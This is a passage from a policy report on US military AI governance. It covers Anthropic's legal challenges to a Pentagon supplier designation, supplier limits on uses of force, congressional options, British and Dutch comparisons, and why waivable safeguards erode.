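Anthropic challenged the Pentagon under two laws, with different results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. The law in her case covers an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. But she noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier.

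On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law in that case covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that motive doesn't matter and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version. It accepted that the company's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech but concluded that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term. Judge Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" as requiring deliberate deception and thought the law didn't cover a contractor that was open about its restrictions.

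Both cases may still be open. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the government was likely to appeal against the California ruling. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the other case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had overturned several panel rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. No later decision appears to be public.

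Without waiting for the result, the Pentagon had moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by early September, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would soon follow.

These cases concern purchasing law, free speech and fair procedure. Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon follows its own AI principles, and internal policies seldom give outsiders a right to sue. Judges are also reluctant to interfere during a war. In April, a D.C. Circuit panel refused to suspend the designation and was wary of "judicial management" of how the department obtains vital AI technology during a conflict, MeriTalk reports.

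### Should a supplier limit a government's use of force?

The Pentagon has a good democratic argument, because voters can remove a government that misuses force but not a company's chief executive. A supplier also knows little about any particular operation. If ten suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, planners would have to check ten contracts before an attack, and phoning a company for permission halfway through would be dangerous. Amodei accepted the general point when he wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

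But the supplier often knows best where its product fails. A tyre maker doesn't take control of the road by rating a tyre for 130 kilometres an hour, and a company that limits its model's use in autonomous weapons because the model makes too many mistakes is doing something similar. A limit based on the company's values is harder to defend as expertise, but it is still an ordinary condition of sale, which the buyer can refuse. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made this argument to the appeals court, saying that the government can decide not to buy the model if it doesn't meet the government's needs.

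That is more complicated when contractors have already built the model into other products. The appeals court majority accepted that the Pentagon could make a clean break without examining every use by every contractor. Even so, barring a company from unrelated business, as Hegseth first announced, goes well beyond choosing another supplier. It could also discourage other companies from admitting what their systems do badly, which the people who set limits on their use need to know.

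On balance, suppliers should be free to set limits and governments free to buy elsewhere, but the public shouldn't rely on those limits. A company can drop them when it wants the contract, and Anthropic agreed to drop most of its own. A company may also be unable to find out whether the customer keeps to them. Outsiders know even less. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A society that wants to forbid a use of force would do better to pass a law that applies to every supplier.

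Such laws matter more when a contract allows "any lawful use". The human-judgment standard in Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the contract could allow a use that breaches the directive without breaking the law.

### What Congress can do

Congress can make rules that the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive. The two proposals mentioned earlier for the 2026 defence bill, one in the House on targeting software and one in the Senate on human authority over lethal force, would be such rules, but in July it was uncertain whether either would pass.

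The House provision would close the largest gap in American policy by extending Directive 3000.09 to much of what Maven does, but the Pentagon writes that directive and could weaken it in the next revision. The law would then extend a weaker standard to more systems. Congress could prevent this by putting the important requirements in the statute. The Senate provision would depend on what "authority" means, since an exhausted reviewer who approves every nomination still has the authority to reject them. As publicly described, neither provision sets a minimum catch rate or limits how many nominations one person reviews.

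Congress can also withhold money. In the previous year's defence act, it withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over videos of its strikes on boats. It could do the same to obtain the Minab report or the catch rates of targeting units. This may be more effective than another hearing, because officials lose access to funds while they delay. GAO has also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier AI recommendations that remain open.

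All this depends on politics. Legislators who support a war may not want to slow it down, and those who oppose it may lack the votes. The annual bill at least gives legislators a regular opportunity to act.

### Britain and the Netherlands

Britain also wants faster targeting. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces so that, for instance, a ship could find a target for an aircraft to attack. The government put the cost at more than £1 billion. Britain's formal rules are firmer than the American ones, since JSP 936 requires senior approval for the riskiest uses of AI and annual compliance reports from each major defence organisation.

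Britain has therefore kept speed and safeguards in the same policy, whereas the January US strategy treats many safeguards as obstacles to speed. It is too early to know whether the British approach will work better. The targeting web has a deadline, and a team short of qualified testers in 2027 may find it easier to extend its planned route to compliance than to delay the web. If the ministry published its annual compliance statements in full, Parliament could see which organisations had done this.

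Parliament has less power than Congress to make an armed force follow its own framework, because the government usually has a majority and decides how to respond to committees. In 2023 a House of Lords committee examined AI in weapons and asked the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, but the government declined. Constantin notes that the EU's AI Act excludes defence, so European law will not provide this oversight for Britain's neighbours either.

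Allies can enforce standards on one another by refusing to take part in a strike, but they need their own information to do it well. In June 2015, Dutch aircraft in the American-led coalition against Islamic State struck a bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside destroyed much of the neighbourhood and killed at least 70 civilians. AI had no known part in the strike. Dutch officers had the right to refuse targets, but a commission found in 2025 that the Netherlands had depended heavily on American intelligence.

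The Dutch ministry did not publicly acknowledge its role until 2019, after journalists had identified the strike. Parliament and the commission then made much of the story public, which is more than Congress has managed over Minab, but it took almost ten years. An ally that receives target nominations from Maven could be in the same position as the Dutch officers. It would have the right to refuse but might see only the evidence the software selected.

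### Why rules that can be waived give way

The rules that apply to American targeting differ greatly in how easily someone can set them aside.

| Rule | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|
| The five AI principles | The head of the Pentagon, by issuing a new policy |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 | The Deputy Secretary, for urgent military need, but not the legal review |
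| Testing that only department policy requires | The Barrier Removal Board |
| A supplier's limits on use | The supplier, or the government by buying elsewhere |
| A statute | Congress, unless the text allows exceptions |
| The law of war | Nobody, although a commander can misjudge what it requires |

A request for a waiver usually comes from someone with a project, a deadline and a specific benefit in mind. The people who might die because of a missed fault are unknown, and nobody speaks for them at the meeting. Board members who refuse can expect a complaint the same day, but if they agree and a strike goes wrong a year later, investigators may never connect the two. Sensible officials can therefore approve one waiver after another, each for a good reason, until the rule rarely applies.

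Repeated requests make this worse. Suppose a testing rule comes before a board every month, and each time there is a one-in-ten chance that the board waives it permanently. The chance that the rule lasts a year is 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent. If each waiver expired after a month, the rule would be in force about 90 per cent of the time. An expiry date takes little effort to add, and it means that anyone who wants to keep the exception has to argue for it again.

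A waiver should also require the agreement of someone who gains nothing from speed. The Inspector General could receive a copy of each waiver, with the reason for it and the name of the official who requested it. Congress could require a regular list of waivers, classified if necessary. Commanders could still act in a real emergency, and investigators would later have a record of the waivers.

Statutes are harder to bypass under pressure than policies, but a statute with an exception for urgency can still be bypassed. The 2018 law in the Anthropic case normally requires the government to notify a company before excluding it. The Pentagon skipped this step, claiming urgency. The appeals court held that any error was harmless because the company had a chance to respond afterwards. Reviewing a decision afterwards may be reasonable when it affects a company, but it can't help people killed in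 a strike.

Exceptions are safer when the rule itself defines them. A minimum review time could exempt incoming missiles but still apply to buildings, so that nobody had to decide during a war whether a particular building was urgent. The rule could also automatically lower the number of nominations a unit may review when its staff is cut. If each reviewer may handle at most 75 nominations a day, a unit that loses three of its nine reviewers has its daily limit reduced from 675 to 450. The commander would then notice the lost posts at once and have a reason to ask for them back.

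Rigid rules can also become outdated. AI models change within months and Congress passes a defence bill once a year, so a statute that prescribed a particular test could soon require the wrong one and keep a better system out of use. A better law would probably require units to measure their catch rates, report them to someone outside the chain of command and reduce the workload if the rates fall too low. The force could then update the tests itself, but it would have to keep measuring even when short of time.
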